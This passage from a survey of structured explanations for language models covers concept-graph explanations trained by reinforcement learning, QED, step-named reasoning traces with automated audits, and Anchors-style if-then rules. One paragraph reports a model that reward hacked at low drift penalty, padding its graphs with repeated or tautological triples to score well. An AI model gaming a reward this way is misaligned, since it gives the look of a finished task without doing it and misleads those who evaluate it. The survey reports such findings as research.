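| With reward model only | 91.5 | 57.5 | 44.5 |
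| With Graph-BERTScore only | 92.0 | 59.6 | 46.7 |
| With both rewards | 92.0 | 61.8 | 48.5 |

Most of the improvement was in structural validity. Among the structurally valid graphs, the share with the right meaning rose only from 75 to 78 percent. Part of the gain may have come from more graphs reaching the minimum length. The average graph had about three triples both before and after reinforcement learning, but the lengths varied less afterward.

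GPT-4 was the best at judging the stance, but its graphs scored low, partly because of the prompt. Han and colleagues listed the permitted relations but not the other rules, so only a few examples showed that concepts should be copied word for word.

They also tried a weighted average of the two rewards, but the plain sum worked better. They explain that weighting weakens the rewards, which makes sense because an equally weighted average is half the sum, so using it has the same effect as keeping the sum and doubling β. Structural correctness was similar in those two cases, at 51.8 percent for equal weights with β = 0.3 and 52.2 percent for the sum with β = 0.6. The sum therefore probably did better because it was larger relative to the drift penalty.

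The gains on COPA-SSE were small. Answer accuracy rose from 97.4 to 97.8 percent and Graph-BERTScore from 67.2 to 68.8. GPT-4 answered every question correctly when given two examples, but none of its explanations exactly matched the reference. This is weak evidence that the explanations were bad, because the concepts are freely worded.

Two people also ranked the human-written reference, the supervised output and the reinforcement-learning output for 100 ExplaGraphs examples. The average ranks were 1.94, 2.08 and 1.98, respectively, while random ranking would average 2. The two people agreed only slightly (kappa 0.18), and they placed the reference last in 75 of 200 rankings. This comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning made the graphs better for readers.

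Some of the trained model's graphs contained padding. One repeated a triple, and another included (entrapment; synonym of; entrapment). In both cases, the extra triple brought the total to the minimum of three. With β at 0.1, the model drifted further and began reward hacking (getting high rewards without doing the task well). It produced longer graphs with repeated points, including one that listed cosmetic surgery as a synonym of plastic surgery and vice versa.

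Automatic judges may miss unnecessary information in explanations. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' ratings of 3,500 explanations, some of them from COPA-SSE, with the majority ratings of five people. The best model's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.72, but no model exceeded 0.54 on whether an explanation contained unnecessary information.

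Han and colleagues describe such explanations as showing a reasoner's implicit process, but their training does not ensure this. Both rewards favor resemblance to human justifications, and the model writes its answer before the graph.

### Human-written graphs as input

Several papers from 2026 use ExplaGraphs for a different task, in which the system receives the human-written graph and only has to predict the stance. Stance prediction is also the main measure in *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026). *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8 percent accuracy, compared with 87.1 percent for the best earlier method tested.

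These scores don't measure progress in writing explanations. The graph also reveals much of the answer, because the original reviewers had to be able to infer the stance from the belief and the graph alone. FLAN-T5-XXL reached a similar accuracy in 2023 without seeing a graph, although on a different split of the data.

The new task can still be used to test whether a model uses a graph it has been given. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, which gives a language model the graph in two forms: a written list of its nodes and edges, and a graph token, which is a set of numbers that a separate network computes from the graph. Removing the written list lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 66.4 percent. Replacing the token with one computed from another example's graph lowered accuracy by only about one point,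 too little to distinguish from noise. A version with a constant token, which contained no information about any graph, also scored 85.6 percent. The language model was using the written triples, but its answers depended on almost no graph-specific information from the token.

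## Semi-structured text: ordinary language in fixed steps

Semi-structured text gives writers more room than concept triples do, but it still fixes an explanation's steps, slots or connecting phrases.

### The four steps of a QED explanation

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, explain answers to questions that people typed into Google. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage from a collection called Natural Questions. One asks how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has. The passage introduces Michigan Stadium, calls it the largest in the United States, and continues, "Its official capacity is 107,601." The explanation takes four steps:

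1. The annotator chooses one sentence that implies the answer, assuming the reader knows what its pronouns refer to. Here it is the sentence about capacity.
2. The annotator marks the answer in that sentence, "107,601".
3. The annotator matches phrases that refer to the same thing. "University of michigan stadium" in the question matches "Its" in the sentence.
4. Software replaces the matched phrases with X and the answer with a blank. This leaves an entailment pattern, in which "X's official capacity is ANSWER" answers "how many seats in X".

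Formally, the annotation is a triple ⟨s, e, a⟩:

- s is the chosen sentence.
- e is a list of zero or more pairs (φ, π), where φ is a phrase in the question and π is a phrase in s that refers to the same thing.
- a is a list of one or more pairs (π, ξ), where π is the answer as it appears in s and ξ is the phrase in the passage that states it in full.

For the stadium, both halves of the answer pair are "107,601". They differ when the sentence refers to the answer only by a pronoun. If the question is who won Wimbledon in 2019 and the chosen sentence begins "She won Wimbledon", then π is "She" and ξ is "Simona Halep", which comes from the previous sentence. Annotators can also match a phrase that the sentence leaves out. For example, "the winner" may need the unstated words "of America's Got Talent season 11".

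The matching step usually has to link phrases that are worded differently. Only 12 of 100 matched pairs that Lamm and colleagues examined had identical wording. This step can also expose a wrong answer. In another example, the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the passage names both the film's writer, Hayao Miyazaki, and the author of the original novel, Diana Wynne Jones. To justify answering "Jones", a system would have to match the film with the novel, and a reader could see the mistake. Lamm and colleagues also tested, in a user study, whether such explanations help people catch errors.

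The corpus has 7,638 training examples and 1,353 development examples. Annotators found no correct short answer in about 10 percent of them. Of the rest, 77 percent fit the format, so roughly 6,200 examples have a full explanation.

A question about where a production of *And Then There Were None* was filmed does not fit, because no single sentence of the passage contains the whole answer. One sentence gives Cornwall for the harbor and beach scenes, another gives a house near London for the island mansion, and others add more places.

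Whether an example fits is not always clear. When three annotators classified the same 100 examples, pairs of them agreed 74 percent of the time on average. They disagreed partly because one was stricter about what a single sentence could establish. When two annotators agreed that an example fit, they mostly matched the same phrases (F1 of 84).

Lamm and colleagues also trained a model to produce both answers and explanations. Training on the explanations raised its answer accuracy from 73.4 to 74.5 percent. However, separate parts of the model choose the answer and predict the matched phrases. Because the predicted matches do not influence the answer, Lamm and colleagues do not consider these explanations faithful.

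### Explanations that a program can run

QED limits the steps of an explanation. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2020) also limited the vocabulary in *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations*, so that software could turn each explanation into a small program. They wanted the programs to answer other questions and so produce training data cheaply.

Crowd workers saw a question, a passage and the correct answer, and explained how to locate the answer. They labeled key phrases as X, Y and so on, and each phrase had to appear in both the question and the passage. They could connect the phrases using only a short table of expressions for position ("before", "between"), distance ("within", "directly"), content ("starts with") and type of phrase ("person", "noun"). They could tick a box if these expressions were not enough.

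One question is when Queen Victoria's funeral was held, and the passage says that it was held on Saturday, 2 February. The main parts of the explanation, lightly reworded, are:

- X is "funeral" and Y is "held".
- X is at most 3 words to the left of Y.
- Y is at most 2 words before the answer.
- The word "on" comes directly before the answer.
- The question starts with "when", so the answer should be a date.

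A parser translates each sentence into a logical form and then into a function. For example, "The answer is directly after X" becomes a test that the distance between X and the answer is zero. The program from the funeral example also works on the question "When was independence declared?" X becomes "independence", Y becomes "declared", and the program finds the date 24 September 1973.

Programs can accept near misses too. If the distance in the text exceeds the limit in the explanation, the rule gets a partial score, which cannot fall below zero:

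score = 1 − ¼ × ((distance − limit) / (limit + 1))²

In a passage about when someone named Brazelton was killed, five words separate "Brazelton" from "killed", two more than the limit of three. The score is 1 − ¼ × (2/4)² ≈ 0.94, and the program still finds the right date.

Like the if-then rule about armor, the explanation is a procedure that can be carried out without understanding the subject. It describes the program faithfully, because the program consists of the same rules, but the program can be wrong. On 766 new questions that satisfied every rule of some explanation, the programs gave exactly the human answer 72 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues then used the programs' answers to train a neural network, but the network does not have to follow the rules.

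Most of the explanations never became working programs. The table shows how many remained at each stage, for two collections of questions about Wikipedia:

| Stage | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers wrote an explanation | 2,065 | 1,220 |
| It followed the instructions | 570 | 343 |
| The parser could translate it | 163 | 109 |
| The program found the original answer | 130 | 89 |

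These losses matter for the paper's main claim. With 26 explanations, which took 65 minutes to write, the best model reached an F1 of 70 on SQuAD. Ordinary training needed 1,100 labeled answers to match it, so Ye and colleagues report a twelvefold saving in time. But the 65 minutes cover only the 26 usable explanations, at 151 seconds each, and workers wrote about 16 SQuAD explanations for every usable one. If the discarded ones took as long, writing them all took about 17 hours, compared with 13 hours for 1,100 answers at 43 seconds each. A better parser would make some of the discarded explanations usable, since the team was still developing theirs while collecting the explanations.

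### Templates for cause and effect

Slots can also correspond to parts of a sentence. *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) collected explanations of events in five-sentence children's stories. Each explanation has the form "antecedent, connective, consequent", and the antecedent and consequent each have slots for a subject, a verb, objects and prepositions.

In one story, a car turns in front of Gage, who is riding his bike. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. For the sentence in which he turns, workers considered ten kinds of cause and effect, including events, motives, locations and possessions. They wrote each explanation twice, once for the story and once as a general rule (lightly reworded here):

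| | Antecedent | Connective | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A car turned in front of Gage. | causes or enables | Gage turned his bike. |
| Rule | Something turns in front of a person's vehicle. | causes or enables | The person turns the vehicle away from it. |

The kind of cause determines which verbs a slot allows. Events can take any verb, motives only "feels", "wants" or "likes", and possessions only "possesses". In all, 371 workers wrote about 670,000 statements and rules for 4,881 stories.

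After pilot studies, Mostafazadeh and colleagues decided against free text because they wanted explanations that people could agree on and programs could score. The pilots also led the team to cut the kinds of explanation from 18 to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. Workers often disagreed about whether one event caused another or only enabled it, so the team merged the two relations. A reader therefore can't tell from the connective whether the car made Gage turn or only made turning possible.

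The structure seemed to help with scoring. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, correlated strongly with human ratings of generated explanations (0.89), and Mostafazadeh and colleagues partly credit the templates for this. But they had restricted the test set to cases where three workers had written very similar statements. BLEU would probably do worse where several different explanations are equally good.

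In all three collections, more restrictive slots make explanations easier to compare, check or run, but leave more cases unexplained. QED's annotators could explain 77 percent of the questions that had a correct answer. Ye and colleagues' parser could translate only 29 percent of the SQuAD explanations that had followed the instructions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because QED's annotators were three of its authors and the other explanations came from crowd workers, but the parser's much narrower vocabulary surely accounts for some of the gap.

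### Reasoning traces with named steps

Coverage improves if the format fixes only the name, inputs and output of each step and leaves the content free. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, used this format to make chains of thought easier to analyze. They gave a language model a few worked examples and a description of each permitted step, but no program code. On 23 varied tasks, the model's average accuracy was 86.4 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for ordinary chain of thought. Several smaller models did noticeably worse with the new format.

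Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write this way without examples. They call the result a Semi-Structured Reasoning Model. One of the training problems is about an auditorium with 500 seats, of which two-fifths are taken and a tenth are broken. The question is how many are still available. The trace looks like this, slightly shortened:

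| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| analyze_input | the problem | three facts and the question |
| convert_to_equations | the facts and the question | total = 500; occupied = total × 2/5; broken = total × 1/10; available = total − occupied − broken |
| simplify_equation (six times) | the current equation and the known values | available = 250 |

This resembles the log of a Python program, but no such program exists. The model writes the names, inputs and outputs itself, generating an output like "available = 250" the same way it generates any other text. A step can therefore do things that are hard to program, such as finding a patient's temperature in a doctor's notes.

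Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate traces that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 had produced for a range of tasks. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct final answer and for correct formatting. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are right, so, as Leng and colleagues point out, training also reinforces flawed traces that happen to reach the right answer.

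For comparison, they trained the same model on ordinary chains of thought. In two of the tasks, the model must calculate a medical score from patient notes, either with a formula or by adding up points under a list of rules.

| Task | Chain of thought | Named steps |
|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Medical rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Competition math (MATH500) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
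| *Average of six tasks not used in training* | *51.5%* | *51.0%* |

The format therefore reduces accuracy little, if at all. It is less clear whether the format improves accuracy on the medical tasks, because the named-step version learned from Claude's traces, while the chain-of-thought version learned from the solutions supplied with the medical data.

### Hand-written and learned audits

The main purpose of the format is to let software audit the traces. A hand-written audit is a short test of whether a trace has the expected parts. In the task with medical rules, for example, the first step lists the rules, and each rule should have its own evaluation step. If the list has four rules but the trace has only three evaluation steps, the model skipped a rule.

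Leng and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers when traces failed and passed each audit. These are some of the results:

| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
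| Formulas | Result formatted correctly | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Only the differences for the rules task are statistically significant. Nearly half the formula traces failed the arithmetic audit with no effect on accuracy. One likely reason is that the audit requires exact equality, while the task accepts any answer within a set tolerance.

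When a trace fails the audit of added points, its answer is wrong 74 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the task as a whole. But the audit flags only a fifth of the traces, so it catches about a quarter of the wrong answers. Among the traces that pass, slightly more than half the answers are still wrong.

Hand-written audits need someone who knows the task. A typicality audit instead reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, fits a probability model to these sequences and flags the improbable ones. It does not use the correct answers. With one such model, accuracy on the formula task was 72 percent for the least typical third of traces and 97 percent for the most typical third. The gap on the rules task was also about 25 points.

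A simpler model that ignored the order of the steps did as well on the rules task (32 and 57 percent). Much of the signal therefore seems to come from which steps appear and how often. Longer sequences also tend to get lower probabilities, so the audit may partly be identifying questions that need more steps.

A typical trace is not always correct. When Leng and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the format for the rules task, its most typical traces were less accurate than its least typical ones, by about 14 points with two of the three models they report. The difference was not statistically significant, but if a model often makes the same mistake, traces containing that mistake will look typical.

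They also used typicality to decide when to generate more answers and take a majority vote. With up to five answers per question, this method needed 55 percent of the usual number of samples and scored 46.8 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for ordinary voting. It sometimes did slightly worse with other limits, and the test had only 190 questions, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in computation than for any gain in accuracy.

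### Well-formed steps with wrong contents

A trace can have every expected step and still be wrong. Leng and colleagues prompted the standard instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B to use the format for the rules task. Each reported audit flagged fewer than 5 percent of its traces, but only 31 percent of its answers were right. The model made mistakes in carrying out the steps, such as giving a rule the wrong number of points.

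Cohen and Cohen saw a similar pattern when they read the incorrect traces from their own experiments. In 78 percent of these traces, they found a step with a wrong output. In the other 22 percent, each step looked right by itself, but the model had combined the steps wrongly, most often by copying a value from the wrong place.

Two systems from 2026 check the contents of steps as well as their arrangement. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that rewrites reasoning in a language with strict rules, so that software can check the arithmetic and the order in which steps depend on one another. A language model reviews whatever the software can't check, such as common-sense inferences. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that divides each step into context, explanation and conclusion, translates it into logic and tests it with a solver. If a step fails, the language model goes back and rewrites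 it. These checks are stronger than counting steps, but translating steps into logic can introduce errors, as it does with proof trees.

### Written inputs and actual inputs

Even a trace with correct steps may not show what the model used. Cohen and Cohen tested this with a task about whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For the claim that Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown, a correct trace has these steps:

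1. Find the sport for "Santi Cazorla". The output is soccer.
2. Find the sport for "scored a touchdown". The output is NFL football and rugby.
3. Compare the two sports. The output is that they are inconsistent.

They then changed the format so that the third step listed only the second sport as an input. The comparison requires both sports, but the model's accuracy rose from 97.4 to 98.4 percent. The model could still read the first sport earlier in the trace. An audit that compared each step with its official description would have found nothing wrong.

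Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its name and its listed inputs:

P(output | name, inputs) = P(output | everything written so far)

To test for this, they had the model perform the step separately with only the listed inputs, then inserted the new output into the trace and let the model continue. With the altered comparison step, the new output matched the original only 57 percent of the time. Final accuracy was still 97.4 percent, because the model often added a second comparison that could use the rest of the trace. Since the problem would not have shown up in accuracy alone, they also checked for changes in the number and order of steps.

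Most steps in the unaltered prompts seemed modular. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, only three showed a significant change, and one of those changes may have had another cause. The test can show that a step is not modular, but a step that passes could still depend on other text in ways too small to detect. The test also measures only how one part of the written trace depends on another, so it does not show how the network computed its output, even when a step is modular.

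## If-then rules for a single prediction

Most of the explanations so far justify an answer in words that a person or a model wrote. An if-then rule for a single prediction comes from experiments on the model. A program alters the input many times, records how the model responds, and looks for a part of the input that keeps the prediction the same. The program has to be able to run the model but doesn't need access to its inner workings.

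*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the most popular method of this kind. If a model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, Anchors might return the rule: IF the review contains "not" and "bad", THEN the prediction is positive. Like a highlight, the rule identifies words in the input, but it also predicts how the model will label other inputs containing those words. Anyone who can run the model can test that prediction.

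### How the search works

Anchors builds a rule one word at a time:

1. The program starts with an empty rule, which every altered copy of the review satisfies.
2. It makes longer candidates by adding one word from the review to each rule it has kept.
3. For each candidate, it generates copies that keep the candidate's words and change some of the others, then runs the model on them.
4. It keeps the ten candidates whose copies most often get the original label.
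5. It accepts a candidate once it is confident that at least 95 percent of such copies would get that label. If no candidate qualifies, it returns to step 2.

The search always ends, because a rule that contains the whole review leaves nothing to change.

Two quantities describe a rule. Let x be the original review, z an altered copy, f the model and A the set of words in the rule:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z contains A)

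coverage(A) = P(z contains A)

If several candidates are precise enough, the program returns the one with the highest coverage.

The program can only estimate a rule's precision from a sample, so the estimate may be too high by chance. For example, if the true precision is 0.92, at least 96 of the first 100 copies will still keep the label about 9 percent of the time. The program therefore calculates a confidence interval and keeps sampling until the lower end is above 0.95 or the upper end is below it. Ribeiro and colleagues set the interval so that an accepted rule would meet the threshold with a probability of at least 95 percent. To save time, the program takes most of its samples from candidates whose ranking is still uncertain.

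### A film review with four words

Suppose a simple classifier gives "brilliant" 3 points, "weak" −2 points and neutral words 0, and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Brilliant acting, weak plot" scores 1, so the classifier labels it positive.

To alter the review, the program replaces each word with the placeholder UNK, for "unknown", with a probability of one half. The classifier gives UNK no points, so this has the same effect as deleting the word. There are 16 equally likely copies:

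| "Brilliant" | "Weak" | Copies | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 4 | 1 | Positive |
| Kept | Replaced | 4 | 3 | Positive |
| Replaced | Kept | 4 | −2 | Negative |
| Replaced | Replaced | 4 | 0 | Negative |

Eight copies contain "brilliant", and all eight are positive:

precision = 8/8 = 1

coverage = 8/16 = 0.5

Each of the other three words also appears in eight copies, but only four of those are positive, so its precision is 0.5. The program therefore returns the rule IF the review contains "brilliant", THEN the prediction is positive. A 20-word review would have over a million copies, so the program uses a sample of them.

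Coverage here depends only on the number of words in the rule. Every one-word rule has a coverage of 0.5 and every two-word rule 0.25. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, point out that choosing the rule with the highest coverage therefore means choosing the shortest. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, define coverage as the share of real documents that contain the rule's words, which is a much better guide to how often a reader could apply the rule. For example, if 30 of 1,000 film reviews contained "brilliant", a rule with only that word would have a coverage of 0.03.

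### Different copies, different rules

The original paper also describes altering a text by replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Suppose the program still changes each word half the time, but now replaces "brilliant" with "superb" (3 points) or "decent" (1 point), and "weak" with "thin" (−2) or "dreadful" (−4). It picks each substitute equally often, and the substitutes for "acting" and "plot" score 0.

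Of 100 copies that keep "brilliant", about 50 also keep "weak", 25 have "thin" and 25 have "dreadful". The 25 with "dreadful" score −1 and are negative, so the precision of "brilliant" is 0.75. The precision of "weak" is also 0.75, because "decent" does not outweigh "weak". No single word reaches 0.95, so the program tries pairs. Only one pair qualifies, which gives the rule IF the review contains "brilliant" and "weak", THEN the prediction is positive.

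The classifier and the review haven't changed, but someone could easily conclude from the new rule that "weak" counted in the film's favor. The word is in the rule only to stop the program from replacing it with something worse.

Alibi's *Anchors*, a documentation page for an explanation library, describes both schemes and a third, in which a language model fills in the missing words. Lopardo and colleagues tried the third scheme on 50 restaurant reviews, using BERT as the language model. It took ten times as long as UNK and produced longer rules. The rules may be longer partly because, as in the invented review, a substitute can add evidence against the prediction, while a placeholder can only remove evidence.

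Text full of UNK placeholders looks nothing like a real review, so a model may react to it in odd ways. UNK replacement is still the default in the code that Ribeiro and colleagues released, and Lopardo and colleagues found that the similar-word scheme from the paper was missing from that code. Anyone who publishes a rule should therefore report how they made the copies.

### Ignored words and repeated words

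Lopardo and colleagues also analyzed the UNK version mathematically. They assumed that the program compares every possible rule using exact precisions, and that the classifier uses word counts weighted by how rare each word is.

Under these assumptions, a word that the classifier ignores never appears in the rule. Such a word makes the rule longer without making it more precise, so a better rule always exists without it. The real program searches only some of the rules and estimates their precision, so it can return a rule that includes an ignored word. In one test, the classifier gave the word "indie" a weight of exactly zero, yet the word appeared in four of the ten most frequent rules from 100 runs.

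The reverse problem, in which a word that matters drops out, occurs even with an exhaustive search. Suppose that a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the rule contains both words, as it should. But the program decides separately about each occurrence of a word, so if "very" occurs m times, all of them disappear with a probability of (1/2)^m. The precision of a rule that contains only "good" is therefore:

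precision = 1 − (1/2)^m

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 0.9375, which is too low. With five, it is about 0.969, so "good" is enough and "very" drops out of the explanation, even though the classifier still depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the released code, with some variation between runs. The switch would not happen if the program removed all occurrences of a word together, because the precision of "good" would stay at 0.5.

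Their results are more reassuring for linear classifiers, which add up word weights as in the film example. For long documents and under some further conditions, the rule contains only words that favor the prediction, starting with those whose weights are largest after adjusting for rarity. The proof depends on deleting words, and the rule containing "weak" shows that the result does not extend to replacing them with substitutes.

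Tests on real reviews supported this result unevenly. Lopardo and colleagues compared the words in each rule with an equal number of top-weighted words, using the Jaccard index, the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for longer film reviews from IMDB. On reviews where the classifier's confidence was below 75 percent, the averages rose to 0.82 and 0.59. They explain that when a classifier is very confident, many short rules qualify and the program picks one more or less at random.

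This may be why some rules look arbitrary. In *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, an example from Seldon, the company behind Alibi, a model gives a negative label to a review that calls a film "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid". The rule contains only the word "flashy". Most readers would have chosen "opaque" or "vapid", and either might also have qualified.

### Comparison with LIME

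LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, deletes random words from an input and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, which gives each word a positive or negative weight.

Lopardo and Garreau applied LIME and Anchors to classifiers simple enough that the right explanation was known. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to each of them, and the most to "good". Anchors returned only "good", because that is the shortest rule that guarantees a positive label.

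The shorter explanation is correct, but it leaves out that "not" and "bad" together are also enough for a positive prediction. A reader might therefore wrongly expect deleting "good" to change the prediction. A rule's conditions are sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary.

They also trained logistic classifiers, whose most influential words are easy to calculate, and measured how well each method recovered those words. LIME did better and ran faster. Anchors had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDB. This measure suits LIME, which is designed to rank words by importance, while Anchors is designed to find the smallest sufficient set. The low scores are mainly a reason not to read a rule as a list of the most important words.

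LIME's weights have a different weakness, which led Ribeiro and colleagues to develop Anchors. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in explaining the prediction for "This movie is not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would be wrong, and the explanation gives no indication that the weight doesn't carry over. The Anchors rule, which requires both "not" and "bad", clearly doesn't apply to that review. In the Anchors user study, people who saw rules also predicted the models' outputs more accurately than people who saw LIME's weights.

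### What a rule implies about the model

A precise rule shows only that, among copies made in a certain way, those containing certain words nearly always get the same prediction. It doesn't reveal the model's internal reason for that prediction. In the film example, the classifier weighs praise against criticism. A second classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "brilliant", and ignores everything else, would agree with the first on all 16 UNK copies. Anchors would therefore return the same rule for both, and no other experiment on those copies could tell them apart.

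The two classifiers disagree on "Brilliant acting, dreadful plot", which the first labels negative. The rule has a precision of 1 but fails on this review, which differs from the original by one word, because no copy contained "dreadful". Reviews that differ more, for example in length or subject, are even less like the copies the program tested.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested rules on new data, but for tables of personal and financial records rather than text. For these tables, the program makes a copy by keeping the values named in the rule and taking the rest from a real record, so the copies resemble the cases the model will be used on. Across three tasks (predicting income, rearrest and loan repayment) and three types of model, average precision on new records was between 93 and almost 100 percent, but the average rule applied to only 1 to 29 percent of the records. These results may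 not hold for text full of placeholders.

A rule's length also indicates how easily the prediction changes. One income prediction, made with 57 percent confidence, needed a rule with nine conditions because almost any change to the record reversed the prediction. The program can also return an empty rule, which, according to Alibi's documentation, indicates that the prediction stays the same whatever the program changes.

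Even a narrow rule can reveal a flaw in a model. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applies an early version of the method to a system that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the system answered "banana" to a question that began with "What", and the rule consisted of that word alone. With the picture unchanged, about 95 percent of altered questions containing "What" got the same answer, including one about what the ground was made of. The rule shows that the system was barely using the rest of the question, but not how it came to behave this way.

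### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors is slow for language models because every altered copy requires another run of the model. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 513 seconds to explain one film-review prediction by Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

During each search, the faster version saves the unfinished rule when its precision reaches about 0.8. Rules at this stage are short and general, so they are more likely to be useful again. When a sufficiently similar review arrives, the program retrieves the saved rule and replaces each of its words with the closest word in the new review. For example, "best" in one positive review might become "nice" in another. The search then continues from this rule instead of an empty one, adding words until the precision reaches 0.95 for the new review.

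With Llama 3, the average time fell to 59 seconds, and the program needed 87 percent fewer samples. The smaller Gemma 2 model ran 2.9 times faster on one text dataset and 4.6 times faster on another, and simpler models for text, tables and images ran about twice as fast.

The precision hardly changed, because the program still tests the final rule on copies of the new review. However, the average rule for Llama 3 grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words. If a borrowed word fits poorly, the program has to add others to compensate. The rule for a review can also depend on which reviews the program explained earlier.

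Yu and colleagues used a loose confidence requirement in these experiments. By their own definition, an accepted rule needed only a 40 percent chance of meeting the precision threshold, compared with 95 percent in the original paper. A stricter requirement would take more samples and could change the size of the savings.

### Rules about retrieved sources

Many systems search for documents and give them to the language model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) write rules about whole sources instead of words. A question may have only five or ten sources, so a program can account for every combination of them and require the rule to hold without exception.

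The user first chooses a condition to explain, such as "the answer is correct" or "the answer recommends an unsafe treatment". There are two kinds of rule for a set of sources S:

- A retention rule is valid if the condition holds for every combination of sources that includes all of S.
- An omission rule is valid if the condition holds for every combination that includes none of S.

Suppose a system retrieves three sources to answer whether a suit of armor conducts electricity. Source A states that armor is made of steel, B states that steel conducts electricity, and C describes jousting. A retention rule for B holds only if the system answers "yes" with B alone, with A and B, with B and C, and with all three.

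A rule for a small set can therefore be valid only if the rules for all larger sets containing it are valid. The program uses this fact to avoid unnecessary work. It starts with all the sources and moves to smaller sets, and once a set fails, it skips every set inside it. If the model answers "yes" only when it has B, the search goes like this:

| Sources given to the model | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
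| A, B and C | Yes | Valid |
| A and B | Yes | Valid |
| A and C | Unsure | Fails, which also rules out A alone, C alone and no sources |
| B and C | Yes | Valid |
| B | Yes | Valid |

The program runs the model five times instead of eight. It can then discard the rules for the larger sets, since the rule for B already implies them. The search for omission rules works the same way, except that it starts by removing all the sources and then puts them back.

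Rorseth and colleagues measured how many model runs their search avoids, using GPT-5 mini on 50 questions from HotpotQA, the Wikipedia-based collection also used for R4C. With ten sources, there are 1,024 combinations. Finding every retention rule for correct answers took about 500 model runs, and finding every omission rule for incorrect answers took about 250. A combined search for both took about 750, almost the same as two separate searches, although combining them did help when there were fewer sources. Each additional source doubles the number of combinations, and the researchers consider ten sources a practical limit for searching every combination directly.

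The retention search took more computation than expected because GPT-5 mini often answered correctly without the two sources that are supposed to be necessary for each HotpotQA question. Only 256 of the 1,024 source combinations contain both, so a model that needed both would fail on nearly all the others. In a simulation with such a model, the program skipped about three quarters of the combinations.

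A second experiment, with five sources per question, found the same behavior in GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sometimes another source contained the missing information. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, the supposedly irrelevant sources included release dates for Beastie Boys songs that came out before The Shins formed. In other cases, the models ignored the instruction to use only the sources and guessed, perhaps from what they had learned in training.

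A valid retention rule doesn't show that the model relied on the source. If a model already knows that armor conducts electricity, it will answer "yes" whatever combination of sources it is given, so the retention rule for the page about jousting will also be valid, and the simplest valid rule will name no sources. Rorseth and colleagues recommend looking for both kinds of rule, because it is clearer that a source matters when keeping it always produces the answer and removing it always prevents that answer.

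## Rules extracted from a whole network or its components

An Anchors rule applies to the prediction for one input and for others that closely resemble it. Other methods look for rules that describe how an entire network or one part of it behaves.

*Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) divides rule-extraction methods into two kinds. Pedagogical methods fit rules only to the network's inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods build rules from values inside the network. Like Anchors, a pedagogical method cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answers for different reasons. A decompositional method might, but a rule about one component doesn't necessarily predict what the whole network will answer.

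### Rules fitted to inputs and outputs

The simplest pedagogical method runs the network on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict its outputs. Each path through the tree becomes an if-then rule. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) applies this method to text classifiers and scores the trees mainly by fidelity.

A surrogate has to be simple enough to read and still match the network closely, and *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes how these goals can conflict. In the earlier example, the rule about the word "conduct" matched a model on 97 of 100 questions. Adding a rule for each of the three exceptions would raise fidelity to 100 percent on that set, but each added rule might apply to only one question and could easily fail on new questions.

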